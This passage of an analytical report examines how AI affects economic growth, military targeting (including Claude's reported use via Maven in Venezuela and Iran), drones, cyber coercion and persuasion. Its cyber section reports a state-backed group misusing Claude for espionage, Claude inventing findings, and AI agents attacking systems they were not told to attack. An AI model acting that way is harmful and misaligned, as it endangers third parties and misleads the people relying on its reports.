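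Randomised trials give firmer evidence that AI caused a gain, though only on part of the job. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which companies gave an AI coding assistant to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. The experiments used much weaker tools than today's, and they measured completed tasks, so they could not show whether the companies earned more.

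Many companies have expanded their use of AI without reporting higher profits. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. The survey relies on managers' beliefs about their own companies, and AI's effect on earnings is hard to isolate. It also can't show whether companies that reported no effect gained nothing or passed their savings on to customers.

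Workers do not seem to have received much of the gain either, at least in the early years. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, but chatbot use had no significant effect on their earnings or recorded hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, so they provide little evidence about the effect of current systems.

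### Why adoption takes time

Many companies do not yet use AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, in answers to the same US Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. It may happen sooner, because technologies often spread faster once early users have shown what works. But a firm can answer yes even if only a few employees use a chatbot to draft emails.

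Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

The delay arose because factories had to be redesigned to gain much from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts, and saved little. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings. Owners often waited to make this change until an old factory was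 worth replacing.

A company that uses AI to write reports faster but sends them through the same four managers is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. AI should spread faster than electric motors did, since most offices already have computers and an internet connection. But even when the software takes an afternoon to install, it can take years to change who approves a loan, who is liable for a mistake and which jobs exist.

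### Growth that a state can tax

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the average cost saving. About 20 percent of work tasks were exposed to AI, in his estimate, and companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With a total cost saving of about 15 percent on each of them, the calculation is:

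0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

Productivity would therefore be about 0.7 percent higher after ten years, which is less than 0.1 percent a year. The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs are old. The 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots and writing tools. If AI affected 40 percent of tasks, half of those were profitable to automate, and automation cut their cost by 30 percent, the same calculation would give a gain of 6 percent over ten years, which is substantial for one technology but hardly explosive.

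The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. At present, adding machines without adding people to run them brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, the economy could reinvest its output in more of them, and they would produce more output to reinvest. As an illustration, growth in such an economy would be:

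growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

An economy that invests 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year grows by 20 percent a year if each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year. If each dollar of capital produces only 33 cents of output, the economy grows by about 3 percent a year.

Automated research could add to this by making the machines better. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concluded that economic growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was not justified. It examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. However, discoveries get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones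 and colleagues, 2020) estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Automated researchers would have to increase in number or ability faster than discoveries get harder.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), makes the main recent argument for a slower change. In their model, fitted to the history of US automation, AI automates both production and research, and growth accelerates. But output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060, because people still do some tasks that improve slowly and hold back the work that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links".

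How much these tasks matter depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and equipment can move freely between tasks, the gain in output is:

gain = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and the gain follows the earlier speed-up formula. When σ is 1, the gain is k^s. The table shows the results when AI accelerates half the work.

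| Elasticity (σ) | Gain if that half becomes 10 times more productive | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.31 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.16 times | No limit |
| 2 | 5.50 times | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1, so the remaining human tasks limit total output. If AI took over all the tasks, s would be 1 and output would rise tenfold whatever the elasticity. The forecasts therefore differ mainly on whether people will keep doing some essential tasks, and for how long. Acemoglu assumes that AI will take over few tasks within ten years, Jones and Tonetti assume that it will take over the last ones slowly, and the case for explosive growth depends on it taking over nearly all of them soon. The software studies fit the weak-link view for now, but they can't show how long testing, approval or physical work will remain bottlenecks.

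A government gains revenue from growth only to the extent that it can tax that growth. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and collects 30 in tax. If AI raises GDP to 104 and the tax share stays the same, the government collects 31.2. If the country spends 2 percent of GDP on its armed forces, the extra 1.2 is more than half its defence budget. But AI may also move income from wages to profits, which many countries tax more lightly and which companies can often book abroad. If this shift cut the tax share to 28 percent, the government would collect 29.1, less than it did before the growth.

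The government of a developer's home country may collect some money sooner than governments elsewhere. Anthropic expects tax obligations of about $3.8 billion when it gives employees the shares it promised them, although it made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. A country whose companies only buy access to Claude gets none of that tax and has to wait for higher profits, wages or spending at home.

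## From AI capability to military strength

A government can spend the revenue from growth on weapons, but it can also use AI directly in its armed forces. AI can help staff officers find and choose targets, steer weapons, speed up weapons research, and make production and supply cheaper. Each of these uses also needs things a model can't provide, such as missiles, sea trials or a commander's decision about what is worth attacking.

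### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each possible result matters, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the danger to the houses beside it. When AI makes prediction easier, armies need more judgment, because an army that finds ten times as many launchers has ten times as many of these decisions to make.

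How useful AI is therefore depends on how much data an army has and how clearly somebody can state the goal in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorted military tasks on this basis:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

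Language models have since become able to draft a plan and list the objections to it, so the distinction between prediction and judgment is less clear. The main point still holds, because judgment in this sense is about whose priorities count. Even if a better model can estimate how likely a strike is to widen a war, a government still has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

### Intelligence and planning

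The US military's main AI software for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The software takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on a map. The software then ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user picks one and orders the attack.

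The best evidence of a gain comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq War. Much of that gain may have come from putting the data in one place. Maven's founding director said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting it. An anonymous official has credited language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed but has not published the measurements behind that figure.

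Planning is harder to improve because nobody can easily check the output. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) points out that an officer can look at a picture to see whether software has labelled a tank correctly, but can't know beforehand whether a plan will work. Even the result is a poor guide, since a plan that failed may have been the best available. Pfaff concludes that the advantage goes to the side whose people and software adapt faster together, not simply to the side that decides faster.

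The enemy also adapts. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that AI might help the side that is hiding more than the side that is looking. Their full essay, in War on the Rocks, proposed "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. Burdette and colleagues reached a similar view in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report notes that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no amount of computing is guaranteed to solve quickly. This protects the hiding side less than it seems to, because an attacker can often manage with an approximate answer.

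### Caracas and Iran

In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the forces had used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), and Anthropic declined to comment on any specific operation (Small Wars Journal, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid*, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how the model was used, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026). These reports do not establish what Claude contributed or whether the raid would have gone differently without it.

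The evidence is better for the war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations there, has confirmed that it uses AI. Jewish World Review's *War Games* reports that, according to its spokesman, AI tools first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

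Other sources identify Claude as one of these tools. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* excerpts a report that Maven, with Claude built in, helped find and rank targets. The report is based on three people familiar with the system. CSIS says that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to that point, and Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* states as fact that Claude supported the operations. US forces therefore very likely used Claude in Iran, but how much it helped is unknown.

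Counting strikes does not settle that question. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper said the assault was nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he is right, US forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, so CSIS's tenfold figure can't refer to the overall scale of attack.

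The pace of the first day did not last either. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* puts the total by 9 April at more than 13,000, or an average of about 320 a day. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war. After the first day, the supply of aircraft, weapons and known targets may have mattered more than the speed of the software.

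Faster targeting also leaves less time to check each strike. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Central Command has not said how many people reviewed the targets, but if 20 people each worked 12 hours to review 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each one. That may be enough to confirm that a building is a missile depot, but probably not to find out who lives next door.

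The campaign weakened Iran's forces. In March the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent since the war began. But Iran kept disrupting the Strait of Hormuz for months, so whatever AI added to the bombing did not make Iran accept American terms.

### Drones and small models in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine depends much less on frontier AI. A cheap drone with a camera, a small chip and a model trained to follow a target can complete its attack after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre reported that people still piloted most drones on both sides remotely. In the April 2026 Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego warns against overstating the drones' autonomy even now. AI mainly helps pilots lock on to targets and get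 past jamming.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that the models Ukraine uses are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and run on chips with about one-fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. A frontier model is too large to run on a cheap drone, and connecting the drone to a data centre would bring back the radio link that the enemy can jam. Gupta and Reddie want governments to stop judging the danger of AI by the computing power behind it, and Ukraine's use of such small models supports their case.

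A country does not need to own a frontier model to do what Ukraine has done, though such models may still help engineers write the drones' software. Ukraine also uses AI to analyse intelligence, as Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek note in *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* Bego attributes Ukraine's success partly to rules that let companies test and sell new equipment quickly, and cites reports that its drones routinely outperform those of Western companies.

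Drones also raise the question of how far numbers can make up for quality. Burdette and colleagues use a model from the First World War era, Lanchester's square law, which assumes that each side loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it. A force's strength is then its quality multiplied by the square of its size. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, against 950 drones:

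Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. They could also be the cheaper force. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 200 J-20s would cost about as much as 950 robotic fighters.

But the result depends on all the drones fighting at once. If they arrive in two waves of 475, the jets defeat both, with about 255 jets left after the first wave and about 200 after the second. An air force therefore needs launch sites, communications and trained crews to benefit from its numbers.

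Law and policy also limit the military use of AI. US policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons. These checks slow the adoption of weapons that choose their own targets, although a government that fears defeat may relax those rules.

### Faster weapons research

AI could have a larger effect by changing which weapons exist, because it can use scientific papers and experimental data to produce new materials, designs and algorithms. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, suggest that this could upset the military balance before armed forces have time to replace their equipment. They work for OpenAI, which sells AI to the US military and would gain if governments came to see AI developers as essential partners in defence.

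Their main example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because an enemy can't find and destroy them first. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, navies would have sensors by 2040 that were otherwise expected in about 2130. At that point, the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

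Pruet and colleagues also describe how this might happen. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Current ones need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI might help scientists find materials that work at higher temperatures, although as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

The tenfold increase is an assumption, and the paper notes that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. It quotes the Microsoft chief executive's aim of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. But it also quotes a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that better predictions from wrong theories could keep scientists using those theories for longer.

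Even if research did become ten times faster, Amdahl's law would limit how much sooner new weapons arrive. Suppose a sensor network takes 12 years, with 4 for research, 3 for sea trials and 5 to build and install it. If AI accelerates only the research, the total is:

0.4 + 3 + 5 = 8.4 years

That is a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Sea trials take time because the sensors have to work in different seasons, depths and currents. The other side can use that time to build quieter submarines or decoys, and its engineers have AI too. An attacker would also have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time, since a single survivor could retaliate.

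These replies make a sudden collapse of deterrence unlikely, but the risk remains. The US Navy expects a Columbia-class submarine to serve for about four decades, so a sensor network that took 8.4 years could still be ready long before the submarine is replaced. Governments may also react before a sensor works. Pruet and colleagues warn that a state that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to attack first, and a false report of a breakthrough could have the same effect.

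### Production and supply

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best in logistics. Armed forces already keep records of stocks, deliveries and repairs, and the goal of getting the right part to the right depot is easy to state. AI should therefore reduce paperwork and shortages. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service that gives its 3 million staff access to language models, but the number of people with access does not show how much money or time it saves. War also makes old records less useful, since past deliveries are a poor guide to future ones after an enemy sinks a supply ship.

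AI can make aircraft cheaper by removing the pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or training flights, and an air force can keep it in storage for years. But a factory still needs engines, explosives and workers to build one.

A simple example shows how munitions output can limit the benefit of better targeting. Suppose an army can identify 1,000 targets a day, has 10,000 missiles and makes 50 more each day. At one missile per target, its stock lasts:

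10,000 / (1,000 − 50) ≈ 10.5 days

Once its missile stockpile runs out, the army can strike only 50 targets a day, however many the software finds. Software that worked twice as fast would empty the stockpile sooner, whereas doubling missile production would double the number of targets the army could hit in a long war.

### Why armed forces adopt AI at different speeds

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost little but required armed groups to change how they worked, and older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it. Rich states have an advantage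 when an innovation mainly requires money, but newcomers can have the advantage when it requires reorganisation.

Military use of AI seems to require more reorganisation than money, at least for a government that buys access to a model instead of training one. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, a small part of American defence spending. Changing who may approve a strike, or retraining officers whose main job was to compile reports, is harder to achieve with money. Biddle's work on infantry tactics suggests that armies with similar equipment can differ greatly in such organisational skills.

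Several of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed agreed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an unprepared organisation to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". His view fits the theory, but it also suits a company that sells AI, because it implies that disappointing results are the customer's fault. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, stressed how uncertain the technology still is. Decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. If the model is unreliable, reorganising an army around it could be a mistake.

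The Pentagon's record gives Danzig's view some support. Project Maven began in 2017, but its targeting software was not set to become a permanent budget programme until March 2026. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider plan for linking sensors and commanders, and that different services were duplicating work. Changing suppliers is also slow. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over terms of use, its technology chief said he could not easily start using other models, because fitting them into classified systems takes a lot of work.

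Ukraine has adopted new technology faster because its soldiers can try a drone against the enemy and report its faults to the manufacturer. An army at peace can copy Ukraine's purchasing rules, but it can only test the equipment in exercises.

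## Cyber operations as instruments of coercion

Cyber operations use software to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's computers. They are the nearest precedent for AI as an instrument of power, because software is easy to copy and almost everything a modern state does depends on computers. In 1993 the analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt predicted in *Cyberwar Is Coming!* that information would matter more in war than mass or mobility, and others later warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Governments now hack one another constantly, but hacking has rarely made a government change its policy.

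### Why a threat to hack is hard to use

A coercive threat works only if the target believes it and thinks that giving way will prevent the harm. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) explains why cyber threats have trouble meeting these conditions. Hackers usually depend on a weakness that the target doesn't know about. If they describe it to prove that they are serious, the target can repair it, but if they keep it secret, the threat may sound like a bluff.

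Suppose an attacker threatens to cause a blackout that would cost $100 million unless a government drops a policy worth $30 million to it. If the blackout is certain to follow a refusal, the government should give way. But if the warning gives its engineers an 80 percent chance of fixing the vulnerability in time, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the government should refuse. Warnings weaken conventional military threats less, because an army can display its tanks without making them useless.

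The damage is also uncertain and often temporary. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) point out in *Invisible Digital Front* that administrators can quickly fix many of the weaknesses hackers use, so an attacker has to keep finding new ones to maintain pressure. A target that expects to recover within days has little reason to make a lasting concession.

Secrecy also makes coercion harder. Hiding the source of an attack protects the attacker from retaliation, but a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't be sure what the attacker wants or whether conceding would stop the attacks.

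Criminal gangs use ransomware to coerce organisations, locking their files and demanding money to release them. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid one gang about $4.4 million. The demand was clear, the harm had already begun, and the payment was small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. Governments have more reason to refuse, because giving way in public is embarrassing and may invite further demands. When the Conti gang attacked Costa Rica's ministries in 2022 and raised its demand to $20 million, the government declared an emergency and did not pay.

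### Counting concessions

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled the best-known data on hacking between rival states. They sort operations into espionage, disruption (such as knocking a website offline) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's systems). In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Only 11, or 4 percent, seem to have produced even a temporary political concession. Most of the 11 were part of long American counter-espionage efforts, usually against China or Russia.

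The three researchers' 2018 book, *Cyber Strategy*, gave a success rate of 5.7 percent for 192 episodes, according to a Comment Central review that calls the figure misleading. That rate corresponds to 11 successes, so the 80 operations added in this larger count seem to have produced no additional concessions.

Neither percentage is a good measure of how often cyber threats succeed. A spy who copies a ministry's files usually wants the files, not a concession, so counting the theft as failed coercion makes hacking look less effective than it is. Only about 40 of the 272 operations were degradations. If all 11 concessions had followed those, which is unlikely, the rate would be about 28 percent, similar to the rates Sechser and Fuhrmann found for military threats, all of which came with a demand.

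The 11 successes may also overstate what hacking achieved, because all of them involved other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. In 2015, for example, China agreed to limit the hacking of companies for commercial gain after the United States combined covert retaliation with diplomacy. Nobody knows whether diplomacy alone would have been enough.

Kostyuk and Zhukov tested coercion more directly by comparing the timing of 1,841 cyber attacks connected with the conflict in Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016 with that of 26,289 military operations by government and pro-rebel forces. If hacking coerced the other side, its violence should have fallen shortly after a burst of cyber attacks, whereas provocation should have raised it. They found little or no effect in either direction, and got a similar result for Syria with 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of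 violence.

The hackers did not seem to respond to events on the battlefield. Kostyuk and Zhukov describe each group as operating in its own "bubble". They suggest that this may change, since armies in the First World War used aircraft for reconnaissance before learning to shape battles with them. Most of the attacks in their data were minor, so the study is weaker evidence about rare, sophisticated ones.

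The Carnegie Endowment concluded that destructive Russian cyber attacks may have helped modestly in the opening phase of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but did negligible damage after that. An attack that disabled satellite modems may have disrupted Ukrainian front-line communications, though nobody has confirmed this. Missiles and artillery could destroy a target at a known time, and the Ukrainians couldn't undo the damage by restoring a backup.

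### Speed, intensity and control

The most developed explanation for these disappointing results is a trade-off that Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, published in 2021, compares to the problems of spies and saboteurs. Hackers want an operation to be fast, to have intense effects and to stay under control. Improving one of these tends to make the others worse:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of preparation to the effect. Hackers who hurry learn less about the target's systems, and so make more mistakes.
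- **Intensity** combines how badly an operation affects each target with how many targets it reaches. More important systems take longer to understand, and reaching more of them makes discovery more likely.
- **Control** means that the operation does what its planners intended, to the people they intended, for as long as they need. It requires careful preparation, which takes time, and limits on how far the software spreads.

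A simple calculation shows why reaching more systems makes discovery more likely. If each compromised machine has a chance d of exposing the intruder, and the chances are independent, the probability of staying hidden on n machines is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If an intruder has a 1 percent chance of being detected on each machine, its chance of staying hidden is about 90 percent on 10 machines and 5 percent on 300.

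Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is the usual example of a carefully controlled operation with physical effects. It took about five years to develop, but it spread far beyond the intended site, which led a Belarusian security company to discover it in 2010. Maschmeyer tested the argument on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited its value |
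|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours | Engineers switched to manual control |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | An overnight outage of 75 minutes | Errors in the attack, and manual control again |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data and cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 percent | Spread out of control and led to sanctions on Russia |
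| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, most of them in Russia | Deliberate limits on its spread |

The last two operations fit the trilemma best. NotPetya spread quickly and did real economic harm, but it hit companies outside Ukraine. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Its successor, BadRabbit, used much of the same code with tighter controls, took twice as long to prepare and achieved almost nothing. Ukraine kept its pro-European policy throughout.

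The other cases are less clear. The hackers who attacked the election commission had little time and overlooked its backups, as the theory would predict. But those who attacked the Kyiv grid had 31 months and still made a basic error. They may have made it because complex systems are hard to control, or simply because they were careless. It isn't possible to tell which from five operations, four of them by the same group.

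None of the five came with a clear demand either. Some analysts thought the power cuts were a warning to the United States and NATO, while Joseph Nye suggested that Russia was reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability. If experts can't agree on who the message was for, its intended recipients may not have understood it.

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, published in Lawfare, Healey (2022) objected that the low estimate of cyber operations in Maschmeyer's theory leaves out several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking can be used in many settings but tends to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. This is a serious limitation for coercion, because governments usually resort to threats when a goal is both important and urgent.

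*Small and Unthreatening* (Johansmeyer, 2026) argues that the financial damage from NotPetya and two other major incidents was more limited and reversible than people feared, and that armed forces should therefore use cyber tools more, as a precise alternative to physical force. Johansmeyer may be right that these tools are safer than bombs. But a government that expects limited, reversible damage has less reason to give way, so his argument supports using cyber operations to delay or harass an opponent more than it supports using them for coercion.

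### Gains that need no concession

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that coercion is the wrong test of cyber operations. Networks connect states all the time, so their hackers are in what Lawfare describes as "constant contact". A state can gain by repeatedly exploiting its rivals' weaknesses without demanding anything from them. *New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022), the Carnegie Endowment's announcement of a discussion with the three, describes long campaigns of spying, theft and disinformation that do too little damage to justify an armed response.

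An article in War on the Rocks compares this behaviour to a fait accompli, in which a state takes something and leaves the victim to decide whether it is worth fighting over. Hacking suits this approach because secrecy makes threats unclear but helps theft. Theft also avoids the need to get the victim to agree, which is where coercion usually fails.

Money is the clearest gain from cyber operations. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A government under sanctions can spend stolen money on things it could not have obtained through threats, although it must first launder the money, and exchanges may freeze some of it.

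Stolen weapon designs are hard to use. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that China had struggled to copy advanced American weapons despite extensive espionage, because building them depends on experience and industrial skills that the designs don't contain.

Fischerkeller and his co-authors recommend "persistent engagement", in which a state's cyber forces continuously work to find and disrupt hostile operations instead of threatening to retaliate and waiting for an attack. US Cyber Command adopted a similar approach in 2018. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, argues that deterrence seems to prevent cyber attacks as harmful as an armed attack, but fails against smaller operations whose effects add up over time.

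Critics worry about how rivals will react. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 89 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were minor. They fear that a more aggressive American policy would end this restraint. They also question whether attacks would discourage rivals from hacking, since attacks so rarely change behaviour. Supporters can answer that the United States can disrupt an operation without persuading the hackers to stop, but it must then keep disrupting them for as long as they keep hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* argues that putting offence first will not reduce Chinese campaigns, and that American defences have meanwhile deteriorated.

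Persistence theory convincingly explains why states keep hacking even though it wins few concessions. Its claim that small gains add up to a change in the balance of power is harder to test, because the gains accumulate over many years alongside trade, research and military spending. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. A state might therefore weaken a rival through erosion without being able to coerce it.

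### What AI changes

AI makes hacking cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether frontier models can carry out long, multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. In 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed one of these attacks from start to finish, though not on every attempt. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months. But the networks in the institute's early tests had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded system.

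In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had misused Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, so the hackers had to check them. Outside researchers complained that the report gave too little technical detail to be verified.

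The campaign was espionage, so it fits persistence theory better than coercion. Anthropic closed the accounts when it discovered the misuse. Hackers can avoid the risk of losing access this way by using a model with published weights, though it may be less capable.

These results suggest that AI relaxes three old constraints by letting a small team do work that used to need many skilled people, prepare operations faster, and pursue more targets at once. Maschmeyer's trilemma would still apply, but attackers could perform better within it. If AI reduced an intruder's mistakes enough to cut the chance of exposure on each machine from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of staying hidden on all 300 machines in an operation would rise from 5 percent to 74 percent.

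Defenders can use AI to detect intruders. If it raised the chance of exposure on each machine to 3 percent, an intruder would have only a 40 percent chance of staying hidden across 30 machines. Defenders can also use models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. This benefit will be uneven, because a software company can install a repair within hours, while a hospital or power station may have to wait until it can safely shut equipment down. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, which predates these models, found that causing physical damage often costs the attacker more than preventing it costs the defender. AI could change both costs, and nobody has yet shown which will fall faster.

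AI may not give governments much more control over cyber operations. A faster operation can do more unintended harm before anyone notices, and AI agents have sometimes attacked systems they weren't told to attack. If a government can't be sure its software will stop on command, it can't credibly promise to end an attack in return for concessions.

AI could help most with the problem Borghard and Lonergan describe, where an attacker can't prove a threat without revealing the weakness it would exploit. An attacker that could reliably find new weaknesses faster than its target could repair old ones would not need to reveal any in advance. It could point to its previous attacks and threaten another. But to do so, it would have to admit responsibility for those attacks, which would expose it to sanctions or military retaliation. The target would also have to believe that the attacks would end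 once it complied, and a state known for constant hacking would have trouble convincing it.

No AI-enabled hack from 2026 is publicly known to have won a political concession. A government that gave way would have good reason to hide it, so such a case may exist.

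## From AI capability to persuasion

An actor can also try to use AI to change what people believe. The actor has to reach people, hold their attention, change a belief, keep it changed, and turn it into a vote, a purchase or a payment. Losses compound across these steps, so even a very persuasive model achieves little if few people talk to it.

Suppose a campaign reaches 100,000 voters and gets each of them to talk to its chatbot. The conversation moves 3 in 100 to its candidate, and 40 percent of those still support the candidate on election day:

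100,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 1,200 votes

If these 1,200 people would otherwise have voted for the rival, the gap between the candidates changes by 2,400 votes. That could decide a close local election but would rarely decide a national one. The calculation also assumes that all of them vote and that the rival does not campaign to win them back.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

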